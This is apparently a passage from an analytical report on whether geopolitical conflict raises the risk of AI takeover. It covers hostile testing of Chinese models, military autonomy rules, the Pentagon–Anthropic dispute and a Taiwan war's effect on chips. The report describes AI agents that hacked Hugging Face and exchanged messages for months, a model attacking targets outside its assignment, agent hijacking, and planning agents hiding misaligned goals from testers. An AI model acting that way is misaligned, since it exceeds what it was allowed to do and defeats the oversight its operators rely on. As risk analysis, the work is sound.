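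The last figures come from TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

None of the main results is about a model pursuing its own goals. In what CAISI calls agent hijacking, a person plants the instructions, so the bad intent is human. CAISI's "CCP alignment score" for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, measures alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Anzen Research, a little-known private auditor, complained that the government assessment of Kimi K3 came with "no intent-side audit" and published its own.

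CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes the usual test for misalignment, in which researchers give a model a goal and access to tools or sensitive information, then add a conflicting instruction, a threat of shutdown or a chance to escape oversight, and watch what it does. An American official whose job is to show that Chinese products are unsafe to buy has little reason to run such a test, because tests for hijacking and censorship make that case more simply.

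Testing for bias can still reveal something closer to misalignment. The American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the request involved subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. DeepSeek may not have intended this, and a friendly tester might not have thought to check for it.

Chinese researchers have also tested American models. The Fudan University experiment on self-copying, which included a Meta model, is more relevant to takeover than CAISI's main findings, though it measured the models' ability to copy themselves rather than their inclination to do so.

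Hostile testing reduces the risk only if the owner learns of the fault and repairs it, and publishing the results helps with that. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other Chinese models that CAISI evaluated. Criticism of DeepSeek may have contributed, though newer models often resist such attacks better anyway. However, CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, and the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months, according to the Just Security essay. The essay calls for more testing, partly to justify restrictions on Chinese models, and for Washington to "degrade" China's developers. A government with that aim would gain little by helping them repair their models. An intelligence service that found a serious flaw might keep it secret and use it.

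Rivals also can't test models they have no access to. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. Chinese testers could not have examined it, and tighter security would make that even harder.

### What secrecy costs

Hardening usually brings secrecy, and secrecy can hide the failures that would reveal a misaligned system. OpenAI let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, study the Hugging Face attack, but asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). The agents had been exchanging messages since May. Even this limited review produced 91 pages, more than twice as many as OpenAI's own report. A classified military project would probably not have allowed any outside review.

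Security analysts usually separate a threat, such as a hostile hacker, from a vulnerability, such as a weak password. *Converging Risks* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that the two can merge with a powerful AI, because weak oversight may turn the system itself into the threat. The federation recommends that governments become able to check claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies' word.

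Suppose, using invented figures, that one takeover attempt in five succeeds without hardening. In six attempts out of ten the AI must break out of its developer's computers, and in the other four it uses permissions it already has, with the same success rate. If hardening halves the success rate of the breakouts and has no effect on the other attempts, the overall success rate falls from 20% to 14%, a drop of 30%. If conflict also raises the chance of access by half, the success rate must fall by a third to cancel the increase, so hardening against outsiders falls just short.

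If the developer also treats its AI as a possible insider threat and stops a quarter of the attempts in the second group that would have succeeded, the chance falls to 12%, which is more than enough. But if secrecy then drives away reviewers who would have caught some of the remaining attempts, and this raises successes by a fifth, the chance goes back up to 14.4% and the advantage is lost.

Governments can reduce this cost without giving up security. They can give independent researchers security clearances and require developers to report break-ins to an agency that keeps the details confidential. A government at war would find both steps harder, since any outsider it clears could turn out to be a spy, as Klaus Fuchs did. Paul Triolo told VOA that the new channel between Washington and Beijing could stay useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects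 sensitive information.

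## Military caution and weapons testing as a brake on autonomous AI

A wartime government that shuts out independent reviewers has to rely on its own armed forces to keep AI systems in check. Conflict might make them bad at this, because a hard-pressed army has good reasons to deploy more autonomous machines, which react faster than people, keep fighting when the enemy jams their radio links, and can replace lost soldiers. But soldiers distrust equipment they haven't tested, because a weapon that misbehaves can kill its own side. That distrust would make it hard for an AI system with unwanted goals to get officers' approval.

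Both arguments can hold in peacetime. They collide when testing a weapon would take a year and the enemy is attacking now.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks targets by radar and destroys them with missiles. Its crew can approve each launch or, because an incoming ballistic missile may leave very little time to react, let the system fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

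On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning from a mission. A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery lacked one set of identification codes, and the Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed. The battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

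Commanders then told crews to keep their launchers on standby. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, describes what followed in *Army of None* (2018). On 2 April another battery's equipment showed a ballistic missile approaching, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution. That order removed the new safeguard, because the system was still in automatic mode. It fired at once, hitting an American F/A-18 and killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

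A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot air-defense system's procedures were largely automatic, which suited a heavy missile attack. In the Iraq war, however, Iraq fired only a handful of missiles that Patriot had to stop, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units. Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault was dangerous. If one observation in a million led to a mistaken attack (an invented rate), three million observations would lead to about three mistaken attacks. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

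John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile system for decades, wrote that earlier tests had shown it could misclassify targets, but that neither its designers nor the people who trained its crews had dealt with the problem properly before the Army used it in war.

### How the American brakes work

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A new weapon of this kind normally has to pass these steps:

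1. Three senior officials approve it before formal development. They check that commanders and operators will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
2. Engineers test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody expected.
3. Senior officials review it again before troops receive it, and lawyers check it against the law of war.
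4. If developers later change its algorithms or purpose substantially, it goes through the review again.

The directive doesn't ban any weapon. It also doesn't require a "human in the loop", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Defensive systems that intercept incoming attacks under operator supervision, such as Patriot, generally don't need the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", so the policy already allows for wartime haste.

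The strength of this brake is hard to judge because the Pentagon has hardly used it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that no weapon had needed the senior review by March 2019. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 revision seemed meant to give commanders and project managers a green light, since it turned a vague process into one they could follow.

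Independent testing is an older safeguard. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because it didn't trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress, and a major weapon can't go into full production until Congress has the director's report on its tests.

Commanders also have personal reasons to be cautious, since they answer for what their forces do and military law can punish reckless or unlawful attacks. Others in the chain of command can object too. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* cites an expert who sees the many specialists on a planning staff as checks and balances. A single AI system might consider everything they would, but it would be hard to find out how it reached its plan.

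### Less time and fewer testers

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink from 94 staff to 46, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The smaller office kept its legal duties while the armed forces were buying more AI.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, which would include much of a policy such as Directive 3000.09. Officials must make new AI models available within 30 days of public release. Hegseth told them to approach risk "as if we were at war" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't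 define alignment, so he may not have meant systems with goals of their own, but he made no exception for them.

The Pentagon also changed which decisions officials have to justify. A memorandum on counter-drone weapons, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, requires approving officials to treat delay as an operational risk and to give written reasons for refusing a request. If nobody decides within 30 days, the secretary's office is notified. An official who approves a weapon too early may never have to explain it, because most hasty approvals don't end in an accident. Personal accountability can therefore push officials toward speed as well as caution.

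On 5 June President Trump ordered the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to rewrite Directive 3000.09. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth, worried that the rewrite could shorten testing and reduce human judgment. His office's questions included how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

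The same memorandum requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", keeps commanders accountable and orders common testing methods. Other rules adopted in 2026 are fairly strict. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes a policy, in force since September, that requires programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified and a person to approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect safety or security. American officials still demand control over military AI, but they have cut the time and staff available to check that they have it.

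Rivalry is only one of the causes. Hegseth also wanted to cut bureaucracy and the civilian workforce, and might have done so without a rival. But he called military AI a race and modelled the acceleration on wartime practice. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants a new four-star command for drones and robots to begin operating by 1 October 2027. In MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders say the military will use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to buy in quantity. Combat quickly exposes a drone that crashes when jammed, but is much less likely to expose a system that performs well while pursuing a goal its owners would reject.

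### The dispute with Anthropic

A developer's terms of use can also restrain an army. Hegseth's strategy gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts, so that suppliers couldn't forbid uses that the law allows. Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon already used, refused to allow two: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei's reason for refusing the weapons was one that a cautious weapons tester could also have given. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that they might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them yet.

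At the end of February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure meant for suppliers that an enemy might exploit. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon, which Altman said preserved human responsibility for the use of force. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate order against the company.

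The June memorandum then applied the Pentagon's position to every supplier. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Anthropic was still dealing with the White House in September, when it signed the accord on internal controls and audits, which did not settle the question of military use.

The Pentagon reasonably argued that voters can remove a government that misuses weapons but have no say over a company's terms of service, and that a supplier that objected in the middle of a battle could put soldiers in danger. The memorandum therefore also bars suppliers from disabling or altering, without the government's approval, any system that troops depend on. This would stop a company from sabotaging a weapon, but it would also prevent a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in its model from switching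 off the military's copies on its own. Officials would have to believe the warning and give up the system, possibly during a war.

The dispute was mostly about future uses, because the Pentagon wasn't publicly known to have put any frontier model in an autonomous weapon. It still shows that a company can refuse and that a rival may replace it the same day.

Congress could restore some limits. In June, a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that the House had passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, but the full Senate had not taken up the bill by mid-November. If the two chambers don't agree on a final version by 3 January 2027, Congress will have to start again under Democratic committee chairs.

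### What jamming did in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a harder test of military caution, because delay gets soldiers killed on both sides. Early in the war, pilots steered most small attack drones by video. Jamming breaks the link between pilot and drone, often in the last few hundred metres of the flight. Engineers on both sides responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone the rest of the way on its own.

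Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS reported in March 2025 that this kind of guidance could raise the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At 15%, an army needs almost seven drones for each hit, and at 75% it needs fewer than one and a half, so autonomous guidance would be worth buying even if it made each drone four times as expensive. An officer who waited for perfectly reliable guidance would have to keep using drones that usually miss.

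Even so, adoption was slow at first. Bondar counted about 10,000 AI-enhanced drones among the roughly two million that Ukraine acquired in 2024, or half a percent, and people still chose the targets. Cost and technical difficulty may explain the slow adoption better than moral objections to autonomy.

By 2026 that limit was weakening. On 6 July a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, a New York Times investigation found that operators had directed the drone to the station, where its software apparently picked out a target, probably some propane tanks. Ukrainian commanders and drone experts were among those who examined the wreckage, and Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. But it is a small step from software that homes in on a target an operator has chosen to software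 that picks the target within a place the operator has chosen, and jamming gives both armies a reason to take it.

The war has affected countries that aren't fighting it. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, calls the invasion a major reason for renewed interest in military technology and puts private defence investment at more than $48 billion in 2025. Hegseth's new command also follows Ukraine's example of replacing expensive weapons with many cheap ones.

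### Doubts in the Chinese armed forces

Chinese military writers share some of the American doubts. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviews dozens of Chinese journal articles on AI and war. The writers worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders couldn't trust, and some feared that AI could escalate a conflict beyond human control. The armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, has also published commentators who argue that AI should help commanders, not replace them. The Communist Party also has a reason to agree, because it insists on absolute control of the army.

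China described a loss of control in a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons. The weapons it considered unacceptable would be impossible to switch off and could learn to do things beyond human expectations. But they also had to meet three other conditions, including killing indiscriminately. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on that basis would have restricted China very little.

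Other Chinese concerns favour automation. Xi has long complained that some officers can't judge a situation or make decisions, and an AI system might look like a remedy. Elsa Kania suggested in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that the Chinese military might be more willing than the American one to take people out of the loop, partly because it had less confidence in its personnel. Journal articles are also better evidence of what officers debate than of what their commanders will do in a war.

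### Which systems could matter to a takeover

More autonomous weapons don't necessarily make a takeover more likely. The drone in Zaporizhzhia carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a hand-sized computer far too small to run a frontier model. Its software could recognise a gas tank, but it couldn't plan, deceive anyone or copy itself to a data centre. The drone could kill people nearby without helping a misaligned AI.

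A general model that drafts plans, reads intelligence and sends instructions to other software is a different matter. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to develop such agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Another project gives three million civilian and military staff access to leading AI models at every level of secrecy. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, by Annett and Giordano, discusses plans to put commercial models such as xAI's Grok on both classified and unclassified networks.

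| System | What it does without a person | Senior review under the 2023 directive | Use to a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that homes in on a target its operator chose | Finishes the attack | No | Almost none |
| Drone that chooses its own target | Selects and attacks | Yes, unless exempt or waived | Little, unless another AI commands many of them |
| Planning agent on classified networks | Combines intelligence, proposes or passes on orders | No, unless it counts as part of a weapon | Considerable |
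| Agent for cyberattacks | Finds and exploits weaknesses in networks | No | Considerable |

The senior review therefore omits many systems that matter more to a takeover than the weapons it covers. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon system. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon in its own right, which would bring some planning agents under the review. FAS recommends independent review and audit logs for AI that supports military decisions, with stricter approval for riskier uses.

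Narrow weapons could still add to the danger if a general system controlled them. An escaped AI would find it hard to use ten thousand drones that each obey a local operator, but it could capture the same drones if one command program controlled them all. Central control would raise the AI's chance of a successful takeover more than its chance of gaining access in the first place.

Ordinary weapons testing wouldn't necessarily catch a misaligned planning agent. Testers check whether a system does its job when the enemy interferes, and a capable agent that hid its goals would do so. Tests like the British institute's, which caught GPT-6 Astra attacking targets outside its assignment, can reveal this kind of fault. An army that installs each new model within 30 days has little time to run such tests first, although it can keep testing after installation.

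How much testing an army needs also depends on how many systems it deploys. As an invented example, suppose each general AI system with wide permissions has a 2% chance of giving a misaligned AI consequential access, testing catches half of these cases, and the cases are independent.

| Systems deployed | Share of cases testing catches | Chance that at least one gives access |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10% |
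| 10 | 25% | 14% |
| 30 | 50% | 26% |
| 30 | 25% | 36% |

In this example, tripling the number of systems adds more risk than halving the power of the tests. To keep the risk at 10% with 30 systems, testers would have to catch about 83% of the dangerous cases. If all 30 systems ran the same model, they would probably share its faults. The extra systems would then add less risk than the table shows, but any fault that testers missed would be present in all 30.

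## Whether a war over Taiwan would slow frontier AI

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all the best AI chips, and most of its plants are in Taiwan, which China claims and the United States might fight to defend. A war there could therefore delay AI development, while most other kinds of conflict speed it up. A two-year war would probably set the leading laboratories back by a year or more, but the delay wouldn't necessarily make a takeover less likely.

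### Who makes the chips

Companies such as Nvidia and Google design AI chips but outsource most of the manufacturing. TSMC prints the processor onto silicon, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies data to the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package.

| Step | Who does it now | Who could replace it in a war |
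|---|---|---|
| Processor | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | TSMC in Arizona, Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | No need, if South Korea stays out of the war |
| Packaging | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan | Intel and specialist firms, on a smaller scale |
| Lithography machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | No need |

Nvidia's chips provide over 66% of the AI computing power in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI. Huawei, which American export controls cut off from TSMC, relies on a separate manufacturing chain and accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025.

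Packaging may be harder to replace than the processors. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor production. Much of the remaining processor production went into phones and computers. If a war left some processor plants running, AI companies could outbid phone makers for the plants' output, but they could not do the same with packaging because they already use nearly all of it.

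TSMC's first Arizona plant has been making advanced processors since late 2024. In October 2025 Nvidia showed the plant's first silicon wafer for the Blackwell AI chip, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's first plant in Japan makes older chips. Samsung can make advanced processors in South Korea, but Nvidia would have to adapt its designs to Samsung's methods, and ships carrying the chips might have to pass near the fighting.

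Estimates of how long replacement would take differ widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that world production of microprocessors would fall to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. The 15-year estimate dates from 2022 and is probably too pessimistic now that TSMC's Arizona plant is running. The 20-month estimate may be too optimistic, because much of TSMC's advantage lies in the skill of its engineers, most of whom live in Taiwan.

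### What a year without new chips would cost

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and would normally have 300 a year later. If a war cuts the 200 new units by 90%, to 20, the total reaches only 120. At the normal growth rate, it would have reached 120 in about two months (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 3 = 0.17 of a year), so the war has delayed growth by about ten months.

Total AI compute tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of that year chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Growth has since slowed a little, to 2.6 times over the latest year, according to the headlines of Epoch AI's *Data Insights* as of November 2026. At that rate the total would rise from 100 to 260 in a normal year and to 116 in the war year, and the loss would still be about ten months. The growth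 rate hardly matters, because a complete halt always sets growth back by a year for each year it lasts. The share of supply that survives matters much more. If half of the new chips still arrived, the loss would be less than five months.

The shortage would take a few months to reach the data centres, because chips sold before the war would still be coming online. Epoch estimates that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025, because installation takes roughly three months.

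Other losses would follow, and the table adds them one at a time. The growth rate comes from Epoch, and the other figures are assumptions.

| What happens in the year | Computing power at the end | Months behind normal growth |
|---|---|---|
| Normal growth | 260 | 0 |
| War removes 90% of new chips | 116 | 10 |
| In addition, 5 units of old chips wear out | 111 | 11 |
| In addition, attacks and power cuts take a tenth of the rest | 100 | 12 |
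| In addition, armed forces requisition a fifth of what is left | 80 | 15 |

In peacetime, chip wear barely affects the world's total AI computing power, because most of it comes from chips shipped in the last two years (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Sales*). In a long war, the chips would get older with few new ones to replace them, and wear would matter more each year.

A war over Taiwan would probably do limited damage to existing AI computing power at first, since about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But AI computers are concentrated in fairly few places. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists 86 sites that hold an estimated 44% of the world total, or about half a percent each on average. Losing a tenth of the world total would take the destruction of about twenty average sites, or a cyberattack on the power supply of a few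 very large ones.

Chips requisitioned by the armed forces would keep running. Using them to plan operations would slow frontier research, but it would also give misaligned systems more of the military access that makes a takeover possible.

### Why progress would continue

The leading laboratories would suffer less than the totals suggest, because they use only part of the world's AI computers. Epoch thinks the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier teams at Google and Meta) probably used less than half of them at the end of 2025. Companies use much of the rest to select advertisements and videos or to serve cloud customers. A government that wanted better AI quickly could order companies to give the laboratories those computers. The laboratories could also switch their own computers from serving the public to research, although they would lose the revenue.

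Existing chips would also stay useful. Epoch found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically appears 3.9 years after the chip's release. Developers switch because better chips arrive, so if a war delayed better chips, developers would probably use the old ones for longer.

Researchers would also keep finding ways to get more from each chip, but the shortage would slow them down because they need computers to test new ideas. A shortage of computing power also slows the AI researchers in AI 2027.

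A rough estimate of these combined effects assumes that the laboratories start with 45% of the world's AI computing power and that a wartime government raises their share to 70%. It also assumes that better algorithms normally double what a chip can do each year, and that the shortage cuts this gain to 1.5 times. In the first year of war, the laboratories' effective computing power would grow 2.7 times, compared with 5.2 times normally. The wartime growth equals about seven months of normal progress. In the second year their share can't rise again, and they would make about four months of progress. A two-year war would therefore delay them by about 13 months, or longer with wear, damage and requisition.

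The supply of computers that could be reallocated to frontier AI is shrinking. Epoch works through a case in which the top two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power, grow a third faster than everyone else, and have about 80% within five years. In that case, few spare computers would be left to reallocate by the early 2030s, so a war then would slow frontier AI more than a war in 2027.

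A war might reduce funding for AI as well as the supply of chips. Insurance Journal (2026) published an estimate that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cut China's output by 11% and America's by 6.6% in its first year. It warned that stock markets, which depend heavily on optimism about AI, could crash. After a crash, investors might not pay for the next generation of data centres even once chips were available again.

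### Forecasts, and a small test in the Gulf

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* criticizes most AI forecasts for leaving out such a war, or including one only as a consequence of AI. When the post appeared, users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave about a 22% chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The writer thought 22% was a bit high. The markets apparently didn't count blockades, which might be more likely than an invasion. A 37% chance of a 13-month delay would push back the average forecast for advanced AI by about five months. That is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters, but large for something they mostly leave out.

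For a study published in 2023, CSIS ran a war game of a Chinese invasion 24 times, and in most rounds the invasion failed with heavy losses on every side. Who wins may matter less for chip supply than the fighting itself, because bombs, sabotage or a few months without power could ruin the chip plants even if Taiwan held out.

Nobody has published a careful model of what would happen to AI after that. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, another forum post, reruns AI 2027 with an invasion to estimate when the American and Chinese companies would reach equally capable systems. Its results depend on AI 2027's disputed assumptions about how quickly AI can speed up research.

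The 2026 war in the Persian Gulf was a small real-world test of how war can disrupt AI development. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, the Strait of Hormuz mostly closed to shipping. This cut off 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and about a third of its helium, which chip plants use to cool silicon wafers. Gas prices in Asia and Europe rose by about 70%, and Taiwan gets 30–40% of its electricity from gas. Iran also struck Amazon and Oracle data centres in the Gulf.

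Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written in April, predicted that chip production would continue even if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. TSMC spent about $3 billion on electricity in 2024, under 3% of its revenue, so it could pay several times as much and still make a profit. Chipmakers could outbid other buyers of helium for the same reason. The prediction has held up so far. The computing power of the AI chips that Broadcom makes with Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, and worldwide additions of AI computing power were still growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year in October.

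However, the Gulf war only made supplies more expensive, whereas a blockade of Taiwan would keep gas tankers out at any price. Wccftech, a technology news site, reported during the Gulf war that Taiwan had enough liquefied gas for only 11 days. The government could give the chip plants priority over homes and offices, but probably not for months. China could therefore stop most of the world's AI chip production without landing troops or damaging a plant, and production could restart fairly soon after the blockade ended.

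### Whether slower means safer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk that delay affects differently. A state risk grows the longer the world stays in some condition. The chance of an asteroid strike, for example, is about twice as high over two centuries as over one. A step risk comes with a particular transition, such as crossing a minefield, and running across twice as fast doesn't halve it. The danger of building the first superintelligence is mostly a step risk, so waiting reduces it only if people use the time to prepare.

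A year's delay therefore helps if it lowers the risk of the step by more than the risk added during that year. For a takeover, the yearly risk comes from AI systems already in use and is probably small now. The figures below are invented.

| Case | Risk during the year | Risk of the step | Total risk of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | None | 10% | 10% |
| Delay by agreement, safety research continues | 0.5% | 8% | 8.5% |
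| Delay by war, research suffers and armies use more AI | 1% | 9.5% | 10.4% |
| Delay by war, then a rush | 1% | 12% | 12.9% |

The hope that a delay caused by war would help rests on the second row. Safety researchers can study existing models without new chips, so a shortage that hit new training runs hardest would give researchers time to catch up. Governments would also have longer to learn from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face.

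A war would make ordinary safety work unlikely, though, because a government that had just requisitioned data centres would decide which experiments got chips. It might also merge the companies into one secret project. That could end the commercial race, which causes much of the present haste, but it would remove the pressure from customers, courts and journalists, who can punish a company whose AI misbehaves. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* predicts the worst outcome if leaders first grasp the importance of advanced AI during the war. They might then attack each other's chip plants and data centres and leave little room for safety research, although enough sabotage could also delay AI considerably.

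The war could also change the size of America's lead. America now has about 72 of every 100 units sold since 2022, and China has about 10. If the surviving tenth of new supply came half from American plants and half from Huawei, a year of war would raise America's total to 80 and China's to 18, reducing the ratio from about 7 to 1 to about 4 to 1. The real effect is uncertain because China also depends on chips from Taiwan. Smuggled chips alone made up roughly a third of its computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate, and a war would cut off most of those. But Huawei's plants would probably keep running unless the United States bombed them.

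A settlement might narrow the US lead further. Under a blockade, Washington could agree to loosen its chip controls or give China access to TSMC's technology in return for peace, particularly if American leaders didn't think advanced AI was close. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a shorter lead and greater enmity both reduce the winner's safety. If war cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 and raised enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.125.

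The rush at the end may be less of a problem than it seems. In the two-year war example, the world would come out of the war with about 132 units of computing power. If the plants went back to their old output of 160 a year, the total would grow 2.2 times in the first year of peace, slower than the normal rate of 2.6. A surge would require more plants than before the war, which could happen if America, Japan and South Korea built replacements during the war and Taiwan's plants then reopened. With twice the old output, computing power would grow 3.4 times in that year. Developers would be applying two years of better algorithms to all those chips at once, and each government would fear that its former enemy was doing the same.

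A delay caused by war is therefore worth less than an equal delay reached by agreement, and it could be worth nothing. A war between two nuclear powers would also carry a large risk of nuclear war, which would grow with every week of fighting.

### Whether AI rivalry makes the war likelier

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would worsen existing tensions and raise the chance that a crisis in the Taiwan Strait becomes a war. In AI 2027, Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan because the United States has so much more computing power. Lawfare describes a milder scenario, in which Beijing concludes that America is close to a breakthrough and uses its hold on American supply chains to slow American progress.

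Rendall and his co-authors also give reasons to doubt that AI would cause a war. Leaders who consider superintelligence science fiction won't fight over it, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres might not end its AI programme. But they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962 rather than let the balance of power shift. They think the danger would be greatest if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

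Dependence on Taiwanese chips can also restrain both sides. As long as China needs them, an invasion that destroyed the plants would hurt its own industry. The United States' dependence gives it a reason to defend the island, but that reason will weaken as production moves to Arizona. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a growing chip partnership between Washington and Taipei, which may reassure Taiwan for now but also help move plants off the island.

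A war would most likely start for reasons older than AI rivalry. China's leaders have claimed Taiwan since 1949, the Chinese armed forces reportedly aim to be ready for a conflict by 2027, and Xi is in his seventies and may want to settle the matter himself. AI rivalry probably adds only a little to the risk. If it raised the chance of war from 30% to 33%, it would add about 12 days to the expected delay in AI development (3% of 13 months). The same rivalry could easily shorten safety testing of a single model by more than 12 days.

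## Whether wars and crises draw attention away from AI risk

The 2026 war in the Persian Gulf barely slowed AI development, but it may have made people think less about AI's dangers, an effect researchers call crowding out. Leaders, journalists and voters can attend to only a few worries at once. Because a war kills people now and a misaligned AI might do its harm in ten years, the war gets more press coverage and more of ministers' time, and fewer people ask how AI labs test their models.

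A war or crisis could affect public concern about AI, media coverage of it or the time governments spend on it, and any of these can change without the others. Suppose a war breaks out a week before a parliamentary hearing on AI. Newspapers might stop covering AI, while the hearing goes ahead because its date was already set and voters remain as uneasy about AI as before. Or newspapers might keep covering AI, but the one official who understood the subject is reassigned to work on the war.

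### The finite pool of worry

The psychologists Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer suggested in 1991 that people have a limited capacity for coping with bad events. Elke Weber, also a psychologist, applied the idea to the environment and called it the "finite pool of worry". In Discover's *Understanding the Climate State of Mind*, she attributes it to limited attention, which forces people to be selective. One early study found that Argentine farmers who grew more concerned about the climate grew less concerned about politics.

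The 2008 financial crisis seemed to support the theory. The share of Americans who named an economic problem as the country's most important rose from 38% in January 2008 to 86% in February 2009, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series. *Despite anxiety about Covid-19, climate change remains a key concern* (Reynolds, 2021) notes that fewer Americans then reported concern about climate change. But Republican politicians were also turning against climate legislation in those years, so the recession may not explain the whole decline.

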